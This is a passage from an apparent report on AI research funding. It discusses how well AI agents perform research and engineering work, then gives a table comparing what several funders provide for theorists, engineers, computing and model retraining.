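Newer models have narrowed the gap but not closed it. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch's own work in November, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026) describes five papers for which agents chose the question. AI reviewers gave the papers good marks for correctness but low marks for novelty, and generally rated them as suitable for a workshop, not a main conference. Theory may be easier to automate than these results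 suggest because a computer can check a proof, though it can't determine whether the theorem answers a question worth asking.

For now, AI agents are most useful for engineering, where universities are weakest. Berkeley's CHAI once needed a separate grant for engineers, and an agent could now do some of that work for a few dollars an hour. But cheap labour increases the demand for chips, because every new idea needs a training run. Many groups would rent their agents from the companies whose models they study, so part of each grant would go to those companies.

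The table compares what the work needs with what each funder's announced programmes provide.

| Input | Coefficient Giving | Alignment Project | ARIA | National Science Foundation | Schmidt Sciences | OpenAI Foundation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theorists' time | Yes | Yes, but closed to applicants | Yes | Yes | Yes | Planned |
| Engineers' pay | Yes, including new organizations | Within £1 million | Yes, for its own programme | Rarely at company rates | Within $1 million | Not specified |
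| Expert judgements | Within a grant | Within a grant | Within a grant | Within a grant | Within a grant | Planned, for independent testing |
| Computing for small models | Yes | Yes, with cloud credits | Within a grant | Yes, through shared facilities | Within a grant | Not specified |
| Retraining a large model | Affordable, but a large share of its call | A few runs | Not its purpose | Mainly through Ai2 | A few runs | Affordable, but no grant announced |
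| Weights and training stages of closed models | No | No | No | No | No | No; the company decides |
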